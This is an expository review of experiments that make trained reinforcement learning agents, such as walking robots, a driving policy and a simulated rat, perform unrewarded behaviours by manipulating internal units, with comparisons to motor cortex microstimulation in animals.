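# Inducing unrewarded behaviours in reinforcement learning agents by manipulating their internal units

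## Rewards, internal units and interventions

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. This method has been used to train robots to walk, cars to follow a simulated road and programs to solve mazes.

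Since 2022, several research groups have changed the activity of chosen units, sometimes a single unit, in trained agents, which then did things they had not been rewarded for. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) used a method they called Policy Dissection to find such units in the network controlling Cassie, a two-legged robot trained in simulation to move forward. They reported that Cassie crouched, jumped and did backflips when a person controlled the activity of particular units. How much such a result reveals about the network depends on what the researchers did to the units and what the reward covered. The reward's coverage is often less obvious than a phrase like "trained to move forward" suggests.

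### Policy and reward

The policy, or controller, is the network that maps what the agent observes to its next action. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained one for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. This policy runs fifty times a second. Its inputs are the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, each joint's position and speed, the policy's previous action and 108 measurements of the height of the nearby ground. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a simple motor controller turns these targets into torques.

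The reward for ANYmal is a weighted sum of nine terms. Two reward the robot for matching a commanded horizontal velocity and a commanded yaw rate (the speed at which it turns about the vertical axis), and a third rewards long steps. The other six penalise vertical speed, rolling and pitching, joint motion, torque, abrupt changes of target, and collisions. No term specifies a gait, yet training always produced a trot, sometimes with oddities such as a dragging leg. A trained policy therefore shows behaviours that its reward doesn't specify even when no one manipulates its units.

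During training, the algorithm runs the current policy, records the rewards that follow its actions, and adjusts the network's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. After training, the policy is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. Rudin and colleagues ran their frozen policy on the physical robot, where it took in sensor readings and output joint targets. A frozen policy does not receive the reward as an input, so the reward affects its behaviour only through the weights set during training.

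Each action moves the body, which changes the next observation, and the policy responds to that observation. This closed loop lets a walking robot recover from a shove. It also complicates every experiment on internal units, because changing a unit at one moment alters what the policy observes at the next, and the rest of the network then reacts.

### Units, activations and channels

The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a function. A layer with input *u* computes *h* = *f*(*Wu* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights and *b* the constants. The function *f* may be tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of *h* is the activation of one unit, and it changes at every step even in a frozen policy, whose weights are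 fixed. The standard driving policy of Li and colleagues has two such layers of 256 units each.

Networks that take in pictures or maps usually have convolutional layers. In these layers, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the input and produces a grid of activations called a channel. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Each position in a channel's grid corresponds to a place in the maze.

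### Ways to intervene

Overwriting replaces a unit's activation with a chosen value, whatever the input. Li and colleagues hold a unit at a constant value for as long as they want the behaviour, then let it compute its output from its inputs again. Mini and colleagues set one activation in one channel of the maze network to +5.5. The chosen value can be outside the unit's normal range. For example, a researcher can set a tanh unit's activation to 3, even though the tanh function never produces a value above 1.

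Activation addition lets a unit compute its activation from the input as usual, then adds something to the result. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, write it as *h* ← *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a steering vector, a fixed list of amounts with one for each unit in the layer, and *α* sets the strength. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, both multiply and add, using amounts that a second network chooses at every step. They edit features computed from one layer's activations, then convert the result back into activations.

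Switching units off means holding their activations at zero. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) switched off blocks of 5% to 90% of a layer in agents that balance or swing up a pole or pendulum. With 30% of the first layer off, most of the swing-up agents did worse, a few did as well as before and a few did better, while the agent that only had to balance a pole was unaffected. The method is good at finding units that a behaviour needs, but it is less suited to producing a new behaviour on purpose because it can only set activations to zero.

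Copying replaces a network's current activations with activations from another run. Mini and colleagues record the activations of certain channels on one maze and insert them while the network processes another. The network itself produced each copied value, unlike a value tuned by hand. The combination may still be unusual, because the copied channels and the remaining channels represent different mazes.

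### One steering loop under each intervention

A toy controller with a single unit shows why the choice of intervention matters. Let *x* be the heading error of a robot in radians, that is, how far it points to the left of where it should. The unit carries *z* = −*x*, and each step turns the robot by half of *z*:

*x*_next = *x* + 0.5*z*

Suppose that training rewarded the robot only for facing the right way, *x* = 0. The loop halves the error at each step, so an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards zero.

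If we add 1 to *z*, the rule becomes *x*_next = *x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), and a robot that starts at 0 moves through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1. At 1, the robot's own correction of −1 cancels the added 1, so the robot has a new stable heading about 57 degrees to the left of the old one. It returns to this heading after a disturbance, just as it used to return to the correct one.

Overwriting *z* with 1 uses the same number but produces a different behaviour. The robot turns through headings of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and never stops turning, because the unit no longer carries any information about the heading. It completes a full circle roughly every thirteen steps.

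| Intervention | Value of *z* | *x*, starting from 0 | After a knock of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −*x* | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Returns to 0 |
| Adding 1 | 1 − *x* | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | Returns to 1 |
| Overwriting with 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | Keeps turning |
| Switching off | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Stays 0.5 off |
| Copying from a run that began at *x* = −1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | Stays 0.5 off |

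The last column separates cases that look identical in the third. Switching the unit off seems harmless until something disturbs the robot. Copying produces the same path as addition, but without any correction. Multiplying as well as adding gives finer control. With *z* = −2*x* + 1, the robot reaches 0.5 in one step and stays there.

Training rewarded neither the offset heading nor the endless turn. Both come from the single steering loop that training produced, and neither requires the network to store a separate skill for turning in circles. Unlike the toy policy, real policies have many routes from observation to action. Overwriting one unit usually cuts only one route, and the other units keep correcting the agent's behaviour. When Li and colleagues slowed their simulated car by manipulating a single speed-related unit, it stayed in its lane.

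### What "absent from the reward" can mean

A behaviour can be missing from the training reward in at least four senses, and they support quite different conclusions.

- **Penalised.** The reward subtracts points for it. Under the ANYmal reward, perfect tracking of both commands earns at most 1.5 points per second. A body rising at one metre per second loses 4, and one that pitches through a full turn every second loses about 2. Li and colleagues write that they used the settings of Rudin and colleagues for their robots in the same simulator. If the penalties applied to Cassie unchanged, its jumps and backflips belong here.
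- **Neither rewarded nor needed.** Ant is a simulated four-legged robot and a standard test task. According to the Farama Foundation, which documents it, Ant earns points for staying in a healthy state and for moving forward, and loses some for control effort and contact forces. No term concerns spinning on the spot, and an ant can run forward without ever doing it. The boundary with the penalised case is soft, since effort costs something in any movement.
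- **Used as a part of rewarded behaviour.** The driving reward of Li and colleagues pays for progress along the lane, for speed and for arriving, and takes off 5 points for a crash or a traffic violation. It has no term for moving sideways. But a car that cannot shift sideways cannot stay on a winding road, so training had to produce that ability. The endless turn of the toy robot is of this kind.
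- **Rewarded only under another command or in another situation.** In one experiment Li and colleagues set the heading command of an ANYmal robot to 0 and turned the robot by driving a unit related to yaw. Turning did nothing for the reward under that command. The same policy had earned reward for turning in training whenever the command called for it.

The last sense is the least surprising, because training taught the behaviour directly and the intervention only triggers it in a different way. In some experiments, the behaviour is even less new. In a small grid world that Poupart and colleagues use, the policy could take either of two routes to the goal, and the researchers later made it favour one. Both routes had always earned reward, so the intervention changed only the policy's preference between them.

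Whether a behaviour was rewarded has to be weighed together with whether it is organised, meaning that the agent keeps its balance, stops on release and can go back to its task. Training actively discourages penalised behaviours, but a penalty alone does not put a behaviour at the top of the scale, because falling over is also penalised and almost any damage to a controller will cause it. In one of the ablations by Meyes and colleagues, the agent swung its pole up, dropped it, and left it whirling at high speed until the episode ended. This was conspicuous and unrewarded, but it was a failure rather than an organised behaviour.

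### What "generalisable" can mean

Li and colleagues describe the motor skills that they evoke as "generalizable", a word that covers at least four separate claims.

The effect of driving a unit often depends on what the body is doing at that moment. Participants in the experiments by Li and colleagues had to take care when stopping a four-legged robot on a downward slope, because it could roll or flip over if it was already pitching forward.

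Li and colleagues trained driving policies in 50 scenes with about two other cars per map, and tested them in 20 unseen scenes with about six cars, traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. During the tests, a person watched and manipulated the policies' internal units when necessary. Success in these tests shows that manipulating the units still worked in denser traffic, but a person had to judge when to do so.

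Two runs of the same algorithm with different training seeds start from different random weights and produce different networks, so unit 40 in one has no particular relation to unit 40 in the other. For the walking robots in the Gym test tasks, including Ant, Li and colleagues trained five agents per task and dissected the one with the highest score. This leaves open how often the other four would have yielded the same behaviours.

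Generalising across robot bodies is the hardest case. Rudin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each robot, and the two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot before it would walk. The procedure for finding units can carry over from a four-legged robot to a two-legged one, but the units themselves cannot. A claim that "the method generalises" is therefore weaker than a claim that a particular skill does.

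### What the network contributes and what the experimenter adds

The central question about all these experiments is whether the manipulation reveals something the network learned or something the experimenter supplied. The two are easy to separate in the toy example. Training produced the connection from *z* to turning and the correction that holds a heading, and the experimenter set *z* to 1 and kept it there.

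Real cases fall between two extremes. At one extreme, someone who could write any value into the last layer at every step would control the motors directly and could make the robot do anything its body can do, with no contribution from the network. At the other, holding one unit at a constant value supplies very little information, so if a coordinated movement follows, most of the coordination must come from the network and the mechanics of the body. Cassie's backflip is somewhere between the two. Li and colleagues drove three units, chose the strengths by trying several and watching the result, and set the moment of release by hand so that the robot would not keep flipping.

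In the work of Das and colleagues, much more of the induced behaviour comes from the experimenters. They started with a frozen policy that flies quadrotors, small four-rotor aircraft, to goals without collisions. They then added surveillance cameras, which were absent from the original training, to the simulated room. Using a new reward, they trained a second network to edit the policy's activations so that the aircraft kept out of view. The frozen policy still does the flying, but the camera avoidance comes from the new reward and the camera positions given to the second network.

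Evidence gathered before an intervention can help to show what the altered activations represent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Before changing anything, they showed that a simple classifier could predict from the agent's activations where the agent would later push each box. When they altered those activations and the agent followed a different plan, they already had independent grounds for thinking that the network represented plans.

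## Stimulating monkey motor cortex and a simulated rat

Li and colleagues modelled Policy Dissection on an older technique in neuroscience. Researchers pass a small electric current into an animal's motor cortex, a brain region that helps control movement, and watch what the animal does. *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex* (Graziano, Taylor and Moore, 2002) reported that half a second of current at one point could make a monkey close its hand, bring it to its mouth and open its mouth. Neuroscientists have disagreed ever since about whether the current triggers movements the cortex normally produces or forces an artificial output on the muscles.

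### Half a second of current

Most earlier studies used pulse trains shorter than 50 milliseconds, which evoke brief muscle twitches. Twitches are enough to map which part of the body each point in the cortex affects, but they end too soon to show a whole movement. Graziano and colleagues used trains of 500 milliseconds, about as long as a monkey's normal reach. They usually delivered 200 pulses per second at 25 to 150 microamps, and they tested 201 points in one monkey and 140 in another. The monkeys were awake, with their heads fixed and their limbs free.

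Stimulating the hand-to-mouth point described in most detail produced the movement on every trial, starting within 33 milliseconds. The monkey's fingers closed into a grip, its forearm turned the hand towards its face, its arm brought the hand to its mouth, and its mouth opened. When stimulation lasted only 100 milliseconds, the movement was cut short. When it lasted one second, the monkey usually froze with its hand at its mouth until the current stopped.

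The current moved the hand in different directions depending on where it started, but towards the same final posture. At 279 of 324 points, or 86%, the current brought some part of the body to a repeatable final posture. Graziano and colleagues recorded muscle activity while stimulating one point where the current brought the elbow to a half-bent position. When they held the arm straight, the current activated the biceps, which bends the elbow. When they held the arm fully bent, it activated the triceps, which straightens it. The same current therefore seemed to activate whichever muscle would move the elbow towards the half-bent position.

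The current caused these movements involuntarily. A monkey reaching for fruit broke off its reach, moved its hand to the evoked posture and reached for the fruit again when the current stopped. If an obstacle stood in the way, the hand pressed against it instead of going round. The movements also persisted under anaesthesia at all six points tested, although they were weaker and less consistent.

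Stimulating some points produced what looked like self-defence. Neurons at one of these points responded to a touch on the left temple and to the sight of objects near it. Stimulation there made the monkey close its left eye, turn its head away and thrust out its left arm with the palm facing outward. Graziano and colleagues thought it unlikely that the monkey was reacting to pain, because the movement began too quickly to be a reaction to a sensation. The monkey also went back to resting or eating as soon as the current stopped, whereas monkeys stayed agitated after a real threat to the face.

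The points formed a rough map of the space around the body. Stimulating points lower and further forward in the cortex moved the hand to upper space, while stimulating points higher and further back moved it to lower space. The map covered both the primary motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex, which researchers generally treated as separate areas. The 2002 claim was about postures and hand positions. Graziano later described an "action map", and Discover's *A Paradigm Shift for the Motor Cortex?* lists reaching to grasp, defence and climbing or leaping among the actions on it.

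### Adding to the brain's commands or replacing them

Strick (2002), in *Stimulating research on motor cortex*, objected that such strong stimulation makes the results hard to interpret. Long trains of strong pulses might activate tissue well beyond the electrode tip, and connecting cells in the spinal cord might supply part of the coordination. Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) replied that the signal does spread, but denied that this was a flaw. They argued that even a single pulse activates widespread circuits, as does every natural movement. They also pointed out that neuroscientists already relied on similar stimulation elsewhere in the brain, for example to influence a monkey's judgement of which way an object is moving.

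The reply makes a good case for stimulation as a method, but it also limits what we can conclude from it. If the movement depends on the signal spreading through the whole motor system, evoking that movement cannot show that the action is stored at the point of stimulation.

Griffin, Hudson and colleagues (2011) later tested whether the current adds to the cortex's ongoing activity or overwrites it. In *Hijacking Cortical Motor Output with Repetitive Microstimulation*, they applied 500-millisecond trains of current at 42 points in the cortex of two monkeys that were reaching or holding their wrists in position. If the current added to the monkey's own command, a muscle that was already working hard should have become more active than a relaxed one.

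In one example, the muscles that extend the wrist had an activity of about 53 microvolts when the monkey held its wrist flexed, and about 295 when it held the wrist extended. The current raised their activity to 827 microvolts in both positions. This was an increase of 774 microvolts for the flexed wrist, and the same increase for the extended wrist would have brought the activity to 1,069.

In 41 combinations of cortical point and muscle, the current raised the muscle's activity from one starting position and lowered it from another, but even then the final levels were nearly the same. When Griffin and colleagues plotted the final level from one starting position against that from the other, the slope was 0.99 and the correlation 0.92. They concluded that the current "hijacks" the cortex. On their account, the pulses make neurons fire faster than they naturally would, and the resulting impulses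 block those of the monkey's own command.

Hijacking also suggests a different explanation for the elbow result. Griffin and colleagues stimulated points that brought the hand in front of the monkey, with the elbow starting either strongly bent or nearly straight. The current drove the biceps to about the same level of activity from both starting positions, and the same was true of the triceps. This conflicts with the earlier finding of opposite effects, although that finding came from a single point and from shorter trains applied while the experimenters held the arm still.

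If the muscle commands are the same whatever the starting position, why does the hand end up in the same place? The mechanics of the body can explain it. Suppose that two opposing muscles act on a joint like springs, with stiffnesses *a* and *b* and rest angles *A* and *B*. The joint stops moving when the two pulls cancel, at the angle

*θ* = (*aA* + *bB*) / (*a* + *b*)

If the two muscles have rest angles of 40 and 140 degrees and are equally stiff, the joint settles at 90 degrees from any starting angle. If the current makes the second muscle three times as stiff as the first, the joint settles at 115 degrees. The brain does not have to correct the movement along the way.

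The group that proposed hijacking accepts that stimulation brings the hand to a common end point from different starting positions. Griffin, Hudson and colleagues (2014) confirmed this in *EMG Activation Patterns Associated with High Frequency, Long-Duration Intracortical Microstimulation*. Van Acker, Amundsen and colleagues (2014) described such end points as equilibria in *Equilibrium-Based Movement Endpoints Elicited from Primary Motor Cortex Using Repetitive Microstimulation*.

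Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, tested the idea of stored movements more directly by looking at the path as well as the end point. He stimulated the motor cortex of anaesthetised cats and listed the activity of 8 to 12 foreleg muscles as a vector. After subtracting each vector's mean, he compared two vectors **a** and **b** by their correlation:

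*r* = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value of 1 means that the same muscles contracted in the same pattern, even if one response was stronger overall. Responses to trains of 50 and 500 milliseconds had an average correlation of 0.88, so the longer train kept much the same muscles active for longer and did not add a new sequence. When Capaday moved the paw to different starting positions, the muscle pattern hardly changed, and the paw ended on average about a centimetre from its usual end point. But the path it took depended heavily on where it started. From a hanging position the movement looked smooth and purposeful, but from other positions the paw followed a curved path, reversed direction or first fell under gravity.

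Capaday's results count against the idea that each point stores a controlled movement, at least in anaesthetised cats, but they do not mean that the output is arbitrary. At four points he applied a drug that blocks local inhibition and causes bursts of neural activity without current. These bursts produced nearly the same pattern of muscle activity as the current had, with an average correlation of 0.90, so the pattern was not specific to electrical stimulation.

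In monkeys, Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues found that the muscle activity evoked by stimulation could be broken down into a few basic combinations, called synergies, which also appeared when the monkeys reached, grasped and moved objects voluntarily. In a 2014 follow-up, *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior*, the researchers acknowledged the doubts about long trains of stimulation but again linked the evoked synergies to natural behaviour.

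Most plausibly, the current overrides the monkey's own command but acts through connections also used in normal movement. Which muscles contract depends on those connections, while much of the movement's apparent aim can come from the mechanics of the limb. An evoked movement that looks purposeful from one starting position is therefore weak evidence of a stored action, in a robot as well as in a monkey.

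### A simulated rat with one network for four tasks

In a simulation, researchers can set a neuron's activity exactly and repeat the test as often as they like, whereas in a real brain time is limited and the stimulation itself may change the connections. In *Modulation of virtual arm trajectories via microstimulation in a spiking model*, Dura-Bernal, Li and colleagues (2014) applied 1,536 stimulation sequences to a model of sensory and motor cortex that they had trained to reach with a virtual arm.

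Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, applied similar methods to a network trained by reinforcement learning, three years before Policy Dissection. They built a simulated rat from measurements of laboratory rats. The network controls the rat's body through 38 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. It receives 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera on the rat's head and information about the rat's joints, balance, speed and which paws are touching the ground.

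A single network learned four tasks. It received no task label, so it had to infer the current task from the images.

| Task | What the rat has to do | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps run | Run along a corridor and jump over gaps | Moving along the corridor at a target speed |
| Maze forage | Find blue orbs in a maze | Each orb collected |
| Bowl escape | Climb out of a hilly bowl | Distance from the centre |
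| Two-tap | Touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 milliseconds later | The first touch, and the second if it is within 100 milliseconds of the right time |

The network has two main parts, the core and the policy, both built from LSTM layers, whose units carry memory from one step to the next. The core learned to predict future reward, and training did not adjust it to improve the movements directly. The core passes its output to the policy, which has one to three layers and chooses the movements. The policy also receives information about the body and the camera image through connections that bypass the core.

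Activity in the core typically rose and fell over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second. Merel and colleagues then measured how consistently similar movements came with similar network activity. The policy layers reflected fast movements more strongly than the core did, and in a similar way across tasks. Activity in the core differed clearly from task to task. These results suggested that the core represents the situation and the expected reward, while the policy produces movements that several tasks share.

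### Holding units at their average

To test this division of labour, Merel and colleagues manipulated units in two agents during the two-tap task. The agents were trained from different random seeds and reliably reached the orb with stereotyped movements (rearing up and a spinning jump). Merel and colleagues ranked the units by how strongly their activity changed during these movements, a simpler criterion than the frequency matching that Li and colleagues later used.

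They then inactivated groups of the highly ranked units by holding their activity at its mean value between the first and second taps. This form of overwriting differs from switching units off because a unit held at its mean still contributes its average amount to the next layer, though it no longer carries information about what is happening.

When Merel and colleagues inactivated 64 of the final policy layer's 128 units by holding them at their means, the agent could no longer perform its spinning jump properly. Inactivating core units left the jump intact, but the agent sometimes jumped in the wrong direction and missed the orb. At several of the group sizes they tried, inactivating core units also reduced two-tap success less than inactivating policy units did. They show the success rates only in a graph.

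Two-tap success could drop either because the agent failed to make the movement or because it made it in the wrong place, so the observations of its behaviour are more informative than the scores. These observations fit the proposed division, in which the core helps to direct a movement that the policy produces. But they cover only two agents and one task, so they cannot show how general the division is.

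### Replaying a spin

Merel and colleagues also tried to evoke a behaviour. They recorded unit activity while an agent performed a target movement naturally, averaged the recordings at each moment, and wrote the resulting sequence into the units of one layer during the two-tap task. This is a form of copying, except that the copied activity is an average that changes over time.

They wrote the values into each unit's cell state, which is the memory that an LSTM unit carries forward. In a standard LSTM, a unit's output *h* depends on its cell state *c* and on a gate *o*, a number between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates from its inputs at every step:

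*h* = *o* × tanh(*c*)

Replacing *c* therefore does not fully determine the output. A cell state of 1 produces an output of about 0.69 if the gate is at 0.9, but only about 0.08 if the gate is at 0.1. The body's current state can still affect the output through the gate, which may help to explain why the replay did not always work.

In one trial, activating the final policy layer made the agent perform an extra spin during the two-tap sequence. No task rewarded spinning itself, and the extra spin did not help earn the reward for the second touch. But the agent already spun while searching the maze for orbs, which it was rewarded for finding. The induced spin was therefore unrewarded only in the sense that part of a rewarded behaviour appeared when it was of no use.

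Merel and colleagues report that the replay worked only some of the time, depending on the rat's posture and behaviour, and was more reliable in layers closer to the motor output. They again give the success rates only as a graph. Activating core units rarely produced a spin, but occasionally made the agent dash in a way similar to how many of the trained agents searched the maze.

The greater reliability near the output is not surprising, because replaying the last layer's activity during a spin nearly replays the motor commands for a spin. Merel and colleagues had also chosen the movement in advance, whereas Graziano and colleagues chose a point in the cortex and then observed what movement stimulating it produced. The dashes are more interesting, because Merel and colleagues were not trying to evoke them. They suggest that the core's activity can put the agent into something like a search,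 while the policy determines how the body moves.

Later work on simulated animals has also reused trained controllers. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the recorded movements of real animals, including rats. One part of each network compresses the upcoming poses into a short list of numbers, and a second part turns that list and the body's current state into motor commands. The researchers then froze the second part and trained new policies to supply the list for other tasks, such as escaping from a bowl. These policies control the frozen part through an input it was trained to use, so this work does not repeat the replay experiment.

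## Policy Dissection: finding a unit and driving it

Merel and colleagues made their simulated rat spin by recording a spin and replaying the activity of a whole layer. Li and colleagues wanted a much simpler method, in which holding one unit at a set value would control one feature of a movement. Engineers who want a robot that obeys commands usually feed the commands into the policy during training, and they have to design rewards for behaviours such as crouching or jumping in advance. Policy Dissection instead searches an already trained policy for units that can serve as controls.

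Kinematic attributes are features of movement, such as speed, height, pitch and yaw rate. For each attribute, Li and colleagues look for one unit that can change it, which they call the attribute's motor primitive. The term comes from research on biological movement, where it means a building block of movement. They assume that every attribute has such a unit, but a network could instead spread its control of speed over fifty units, none of which has much effect alone.

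### Matching a unit to an attribute

Li and colleagues run the frozen policy for five episodes, which are complete attempts at the task. At every step they record the activation of every unit and the value of every attribute. Their standard driving policy has 512 hidden units, so they compare 512 recordings with the recording of each attribute. They don't retrain the policy or need to know its reward.

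Li and colleagues compare the frequencies in the recordings rather than the raw values, which is sensible because a body takes time to respond to a command. Two waves a quarter of a cycle apart have an ordinary correlation of zero, even if one drives the other, but they have the same frequency. Li and colleagues also noticed that some movement patterns repeat quickly and others slowly, and that the units' activity varies in the same way. They therefore hypothesised that an attribute's motor primitive is the unit whose frequencies differ least from the attribute's.

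To find the frequencies, they use a short-time Fourier transform, which breaks a recording into short stretches and expresses each stretch as a sum of waves. For a recording *x*, it is

STFT(*d*, *ω*) = Σ*ₜ* *xₜ* *W*(*t* − *d*) e^(−i*ωt*)

Here *W* is a window that picks out the part of the recording around time *d*, and the last factor is a wave of frequency *ω*. The sum is a complex number whose size measures how strong that frequency is around that time. Its angle, called the phase, gives the wave's position in its cycle.

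Each window is 64 steps long and starts 16 steps after the previous one. The ANYmal policy runs 50 times a second, so each of its windows covers 1.28 seconds. Li and colleagues use a Blackman window, which fades to zero at both ends, because cutting a wave off abruptly would make it appear to contain other frequencies.

They then square the size of each number to obtain the spectrogram, which gives the power at each time and frequency:

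SG(*d*, *ω*) = |STFT(*d*, *ω*)|²

This step removes the phase, so a delay between the unit and the movement matters much less. The spectrogram still keeps rough timing. If a car slows down for a bend halfway through an episode, the spectrogram of its speed changes in the time windows around the bend, and a closely matching unit has to change in the same windows.

The discrepancy between a unit *z* and an attribute *s* is the total difference between their spectrograms:

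Dis(*z*, *s*) = Σ*_d* Σ*_ω* |SG(*d*, *ω* | *z*) − SG(*d*, *ω* | *s*)|

Policy Dissection adds up the absolute difference in power over every time and frequency. It averages this total over the five episodes and chooses the unit with the smallest average.

### Choosing a value for the unit

The match identifies a unit but leaves open whether a positive value will increase the attribute or reduce it. To settle this, Li and colleagues go back to the phase. They choose one frequency, subtract the attribute's phase from the unit's phase in each window, and average the differences over all windows and episodes. The result is *p*, which they convert into a coefficient:

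*ρ* = 1 − |2*p*| / *π*

| Phase difference *p* | How the unit and the attribute move | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In step | 1 |
| *π*/4 | An eighth of a cycle apart | 0.5 |
| *π*/2 | A quarter of a cycle apart | 0 |
| *π* | In opposite directions | −1 |

They then overwrite the unit's output with

*v* = *cρ*

where *c* sets the strength. If *ρ* is positive, a positive output should increase the attribute, and if *ρ* is negative, a negative output should increase it. The opposite output should reduce it.

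Behind this rule is a simple model of how a unit affects the body. Li and colleagues assume that the unit's output sets the attribute's rate of change, which they write as *f*(*v*). If they hold the output at *v* from time *t*₀ to *t*₁, the attribute changes according to

*s*(*t*₁) = *s*(*t*₀) + ∫ *f*(*v*) d*t*

with the integral running from *t*₀ to *t*₁. For example, suppose that a certain output slows a car by 2 metres per second every second. Three seconds of it would take the car from 20 metres per second to 14. In this model, *f* depends only on *v*. In a real closed loop it also depends on the state of the body and on the other units.

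Li and colleagues usually find *c* by trying several values and watching what the agent does. The alternative is a PID controller, a standard feedback controller which sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. On their project page, they describe using one to set the output of a yaw-rate unit so that a robot follows a target heading.

These two ways of setting *c* differ in how much the experimenter contributes. The toy robot described earlier turned endlessly when its unit was held at 1. If an outside controller instead sets the unit to 1 − *x*, the difference between a target heading of 1 and the current heading *x*, the robot settles at the target. It also settled there under activation addition, but here the outside controller provides the correction. A policy steered by a PID controller may therefore follow a heading precisely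 even if the network contributes nothing to holding it.

### Combining units into behaviours

A behaviour often involves several attributes. Li and colleagues describe Cassie's backflip as an increase in height, pitch and knee force, so they drive the units matched to those three attributes together. If the knees push with unequal force, the robot starts to roll sideways. Driving a fourth unit, matched to roll, can cancel that motion.

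The list that pairs each behaviour with its units is called the stimulation-evoked map, after the maps that neuroscientists made by stimulating the motor cortex. When a person presses the key for a behaviour, the program overwrites the units listed for that behaviour until the person presses another key or a preset time runs out. One key restores the default, in which the program overwrites nothing.

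A person writes this map from the units that the matching procedure finds. The procedure can find a unit for pitch, but a person has to work out which attributes a backflip needs. The procedure does not search the network for a backflip itself, and the recordings don't need to contain one.

Students on the UCLA RL Course (2022) worked with the released driving code and printed the part that lists the units and values. All three commands use layer 0, the first of the two hidden layers.

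| Command | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the left lane | 1 | −8.5 |
| Change to the right lane | 1 | 7 |
| Brake | 249 | −20 |

A single unit controls lane changes in both directions, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. The two values differ in magnitude. Since a unit has only one *ρ* for a given attribute, *c* was probably tuned separately for each direction.

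The values are also very large. The standard driving policy uses tanh, so its units normally produce outputs between −1 and 1. Replacing such an output with −20 sends the next layer a signal at least twenty times stronger than the unit could produce. Suppose a unit in the next layer gives this input a weight of 0.1 and would otherwise be at 0. The −20 adds −2 to that unit's sum, which moves its activation to tanh(−2), or about −0.96. One overwritten unit can therefore push many units in the next layer close to their limits. The braking command may still use a connection that the policy learned for controlling speed, but at a strength that never occurred in training.

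The students also added commands that make the car brake and change lanes at the same time. They kept unit 1 for the lane change but used unit 20 at −20 for the braking, where the original command uses unit 249. They demonstrated the result in a video but didn't explain why they changed the braking unit. If unit 20 does slow the car, at least two units can control speed, which conflicts with the assumption of one motor primitive per attribute.

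### How far the matching can be trusted

Some unit always has the smallest discrepancy, even in an untrained network with random weights or for an attribute that the policy cannot influence. A small discrepancy makes a unit a candidate, but only driving the unit can show whether it has any effect.

Li and colleagues drive their units and argue that the resulting behaviour demonstrates causality as well as correlation. This is right for individual units. If the car slows whenever a person overwrites unit 249, the overwriting causes the slowing. But this doesn't show that frequency matching is a good way to find such units. A large share of the 512 units might alter the car's speed if overwritten with a value of −20. Testing the matching itself would require driving randomly chosen units, or the second- and tenth-best matches, at the same strength and comparing the results. Li and colleagues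 describe no such comparison.

A close match can also come from a unit that only tracks what the body is doing. The driving policy receives the car's speed as an input, so a first-layer unit that passed this input on would match the speed almost perfectly. A unit that controlled the throttle might match it less well, because speed also depends on momentum and the road. The braking result is some evidence that the chosen unit did more than track speed. Li and colleagues slowed the car by giving a negative value to a unit positively related to speed. If the unit only tracked speed, this would have acted as a false reading of low speed, which should not make a policy brake when it is rewarded for driving fast. However, an output of −20 is so far from the unit's normal values that the policy's response is hard to interpret.

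Walking makes the matching harder. In a steady gait, the legs, joints and body all move in a repeating cycle, and many units repeat with it. If the left and right knees of a two-legged robot do the same thing half a cycle apart, their forces have almost identical spectrograms, because a spectrogram contains no phase. The units that control the knees also have almost identical spectrograms, so the procedure cannot distinguish them, although activating the wrong one could tip the robot over. The timing information in the spectrogram helps little, since every window of a steady walk looks much like the last. The method suits driving better, because bends and changes of speed come at irregular moments.

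The scale of the recordings matters too. Power grows with the square of a wave's height, and the discrepancy formula subtracts one power from another without first putting the two signals on a common scale. Suppose that a robot's speed varies by 0.2 metres per second around its average, and that two units vary at exactly the same frequency, unit A by 0.3 and unit B by 0.7. Leaving out the average and the constant factors that all three signals share, the comparison depends on how someone recorded the speed:

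| | Speed in metres per second | Speed in kilometres per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the speed wave | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Power of the speed wave | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Discrepancy with unit A (power 0.09) | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Discrepancy with unit B (power 0.49) | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Unit chosen | A | B |

The robot moves the same way in both columns, but the chosen unit is different. In other cases the formula can select a unit that barely varies and has the wrong frequency. If an attribute varies by only 0.1, its power is 0.01. A unit with exactly the right frequency that varies by 0.8 then has a discrepancy of 0.63, while an unrelated unit that varies by 0.05 has a discrepancy of about 0.01, so the formula selects the unrelated unit.

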